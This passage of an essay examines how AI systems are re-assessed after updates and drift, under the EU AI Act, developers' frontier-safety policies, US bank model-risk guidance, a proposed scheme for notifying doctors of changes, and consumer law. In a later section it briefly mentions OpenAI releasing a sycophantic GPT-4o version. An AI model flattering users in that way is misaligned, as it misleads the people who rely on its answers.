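A rule that applies only when the system changes does not cover drift. Article 72 of the Act does, and its text is reproduced in Springlex's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024). Providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and use it to evaluate whether the systems still comply. The Act does not set how often they must do this. Some of the data may come from the organisations that use the systems, which matters because a hospital, for example, usually learns what happened to a patient before the software company does.

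The original text of the EU AI Act, quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, called for a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, dropped the binding template. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary one. Providers can therefore fit their monitoring to the product, but they may measure different things.

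The same amendment postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed purposes such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such laws, lists the monitoring duty in Article 72 as applying to some of these products since 2 August 2026. The amendment did not postpone Article 72 itself, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see whom the monitoring duty could bind before those rules apply.

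Older systems get a further exemption. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

This spares companies from reassessing products that were legal when first sold, but it also gives them a reason not to change old designs. A company that sells private employers a hiring tool it first released in November 2027 could keep selling it for years while the applicants and the jobs changed. If the company then redesigned the tool to correct the resulting errors, it would have to meet the full requirements for the first time.

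### General-purpose models and their developers

Most of these rules compare a changed system with one that somebody has already assessed for a stated purpose. CERRE points out that a general assistant has no such starting point. If a company builds a recruiting tool on a general assistant, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it. If personnel staff use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare two candidates, it is less clear whether anyone has to carry out an assessment.

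A voluntary EU code of practice from July 2025 adds triggers and intervals for re-assessing the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers who sign it assess severe risks, such as help with chemical weapons or large cyberattacks, and report to the AI Office. They have to update the report if they have reason to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Reasons include further training or new tools that materially change what the model can do, a serious incident, and better tests that cast doubt on the old ones. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, the developer has to finish the new assessment before releasing that change. Developers also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

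The code thus combines triggers with a schedule, as the cheapest plans did for the accounting practice. But it concerns catastrophic risks, so an update that doubled the number of wrong answers about depreciation would not require a new report.

Developers' own policies have a similar focus. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covered every frontier model the company planned to release, significant changes in how it deployed existing ones, and small updates that turned out to be unexpectedly more capable. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, called for a full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) of the last model the company had fully assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

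The six-month rule handled many small updates by counting them together. But both policies were meant to catch models that had become more capable and therefore more dangerous, while the accounting practice mostly worries about a model that has become worse. Anthropic's April 2026 promise to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt is closer to what ordinary users need.

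A developer that halts a model after an incident also has to decide what would justify restarting it. Weeks without another incident are not evidence that the model is safe to restart if it wasn't running. If the developer restores an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, it can rely on that version's record. A repaired version needs a new test of the original fault and of whatever the repair may have broken. The developer usually chooses this test itself and decides whether the model has passed.

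In the EU, such promises can become enforceable. Under the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the AI Office supervises many products whose makers also developed the underlying model. If a company under investigation offers commitments, the Office can make them binding. It can reopen the case if the company breaks them or if the facts behind the decision change materially. It can also impose fines, and periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply. But the Office can enforce only duties that the Act imposes, and the Act doesn't require a new version to be as good at a task such as tax as the previous one.

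### Banks in the United States

Banks have long used statistical models to decide, for example, who gets a loan. Under SR 11-7, the guidance that American regulators issued in 2011, a bank was supposed to review each model at least once a year to see whether it was working as intended. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced this with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which sets no fixed interval. How often a bank validates a model now depends on the model's purpose and methods, how often and how much it changes, and the data available.

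The cost model in the previous section supports this flexibility. A yearly review is too rare for a model that decides thousands of loans a week and perhaps too frequent for one that forecasts demand for stationery. But a bank that wants to save money can more easily postpone a review with no fixed date than one due every year.

The guidance covers drift more explicitly than the other regimes. Ongoing monitoring is supposed to show whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. Banks compare predictions with what happened, such as which borrowers failed to repay, and may then adjust the model's results, recalibrate it or rebuild it. A bank that wants to use a model for something new should consider further analysis of that use. Even a model that a bank considers too unimportant for full validation needs some monitoring, partly to notice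 if it becomes important, as happened at the accounting practice when an adviser began pasting answers into letters to clients.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also want the checking to involve "effective challenge" from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. In a small firm, this would at least mean that the partner who chose the assistant shouldn't be the only one grading its answers.

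An organisation that buys a model from a vendor still needs to check it. According to the clearest official statement on this, sound practice is to validate the product, monitor it and compare its results with real outcomes, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. Banks should use their general risk management to decide on controls for these. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) mentions that the agencies plan to ask for information about such systems. For now, banks have more detailed guidance on re-validating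 a credit risk formula than on re-validating an AI assistant that its provider may soon change.

### Telling users about changes that matter

An update that legally needs no new assessment can still undermine what users have learned about a system. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a program that helps doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and watch. After eight months of use, the hospitals' scanners get new firmware, and the provider retrains the program on recent cases. Overall performance improves slightly. But the program now recommends a transfer more often for some elderly patients and changes its recommendation in some borderline cases, so part of what the doctors know about it is out of date.

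Ferrario and Hatherley still oppose announcing every change, because that would overload users and disrupt their work. But saying nothing would leave the doctors relying on outdated experience, and stopping all updates would let the program fall behind as patients and equipment changed.

Their alternative has three steps:

1. The provider decides in advance which measures define whether the system works properly, such as its accuracy, its robustness or how well people can oversee it.
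2. It divides the possible results into a few levels. In a simple case, any accuracy above 90% might belong to the top level. A fall to a lower level leads to a reassessment, a return to the old version or some other response.
3. If the system stays in its level, the provider calculates how far the measures have moved since the system was first deployed. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it tells the users.

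The distance can simply be the sum of the sizes of all the changes, whether up or down. Suppose the stroke program's overall accuracy rises from 92% to 93%, while its accuracy for patients over 75 falls from 90% to 84%. The distance is 1 + 6 = 7 percentage points. With a threshold of 5, the doctors would get a notice, although the program is better overall and still in its top level. Whether they get one also depends on which measures the provider chooses. If it measured only overall accuracy, the distance would be 1 and the doctors would get no notice.

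Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short message inside the program with the date of the update and a warning that recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed. Doctors could tap it for details, and auditors would get a full record. The hospital would also confirm that it had received the notice.

The proposal would help settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose that, four days after the update, a patient should have been transferred but wasn't, and then got worse. The provider can show that the program was still within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it installed the program, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed. Under the proposal, the provider would have either sent a notice or recorded its decision that the change was too small for one, and investigators could examine that decision.

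One weakness is the comparison with the first deployment. It prevents a provider from making a large change through many small ones, but it can miss a change that users would notice. If a provider changes a program and restores the original a year later, the distance falls back to zero and the rule requires no notice, even though the doctors have spent that year getting used to the other version. Once the distance has passed the threshold, every later update triggers a notice, however small, unless the provider resets the starting point. Comparing each version with both the first one and the one users last heard about would catch the reversal, though resetting the starting point after each notice may be simpler.

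Nobody has shown that the method works in practice, and Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measures and thresholds to further research. Providers would also set the thresholds for their own products. A provider of a general assistant could publish a complete list of changes and send alerts only about the large ones. Preferably, users could choose alerts by subject, so that an accountant could ask to hear only about tax.

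### Who falls outside the rules

None of these rules covers the accounting practice. Its assistant is not a medical device, and the EU doesn't list tax advice to private clients as a high-risk purpose. The practice isn't a bank, and the bank guidance would exclude a generative assistant anyway. No rule described so far requires anyone to check the assistant's tax answers, even if the provider replaces the model and the error rate doubles.

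People who use a general assistant at home are in much the same position, even when the stakes are high. The FDA regulates software that its maker intends for medical purposes, so a general chatbot doesn't become a medical device when someone asks it whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets.

In the EU, a 2019 directive on digital content and services gives consumers some protection. If a company changes a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract, it must have a valid reason stated in the contract and must inform consumers clearly. If the change harms their use of the service more than slightly, the company must tell them reasonably in advance, and they can generally cancel without charge within 30 days. The right to cancel helps little if they can't tell that the service's answers have become worse, and the directive doesn't require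 the company to test for that.

The rules also barely cover changes in a user's circumstances, such as a pregnancy or a move to Scotland. A hospital or bank has staff who can watch for new uses of a system, but someone using one at home doesn't.

### How much of the burden providers should carry

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that there is a good case for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For changes to a model, that is usually the provider. It knows when it made the change, has the old version for comparison, can undo the update, and can test once for everybody. A $50,000 test for a million customers costs five cents per customer, while the accounting practice pays $200 for a small check that only it can use.

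Providers also have a reason to test too little if they don't bear the cost of mistakes. Switching to a cheaper model saves the provider money immediately, but if the new model gives a wrong answer about a tax deduction, the client can lose money years later and may never connect the loss with the update. A duty to test and publish the results would make such harm harder to ignore.

One objection is that the provider doesn't know its customers' work. CERRE argues that a provider serving many customers through an API may find it difficult or impossible to monitor everything they do with its system. A user who moves to Edinburgh can check his saved address in a minute. For the company to discover that he had moved and was still getting English tax rates, it would have to examine his conversations, which he might well dislike more than the error.

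Making providers responsible doesn't ensure that their tests are good, either. OpenAI tested the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before releasing it, and Anthropic tested the length limits that made Claude Code worse, but both missed problems that customers noticed. Customers might have been slower to complain if they had assumed that the law ensured adequate testing.

A duty to reassess after every update could also delay repairs. When OpenAI corrected the way two of its models read images in September 2026, the faulty versions had been out for three days. A compulsory three-month assessment would have left customers with the fault for three months longer. A plan like the FDA's could avoid this by allowing quick repairs that pass a test chosen in advance. Fixed costs also burden small companies more, since the $50,000 test comes to $50 per customer for a developer with 1,000 customers.

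These objections count against making providers responsible for everything, but much less against requiring providers to announce changes that could affect users, test each new version on common subjects and keep the old one available long enough for customers to compare the two. The tax-software company that builds the practice's assistant could then test it on tax questions, since it chose the model and wrote the instructions. The practice would still have to check the assistant on its own clients' cases, especially those involving foreign income, and decide whether the error rate was low enough for letters that nobody reads before they go out.
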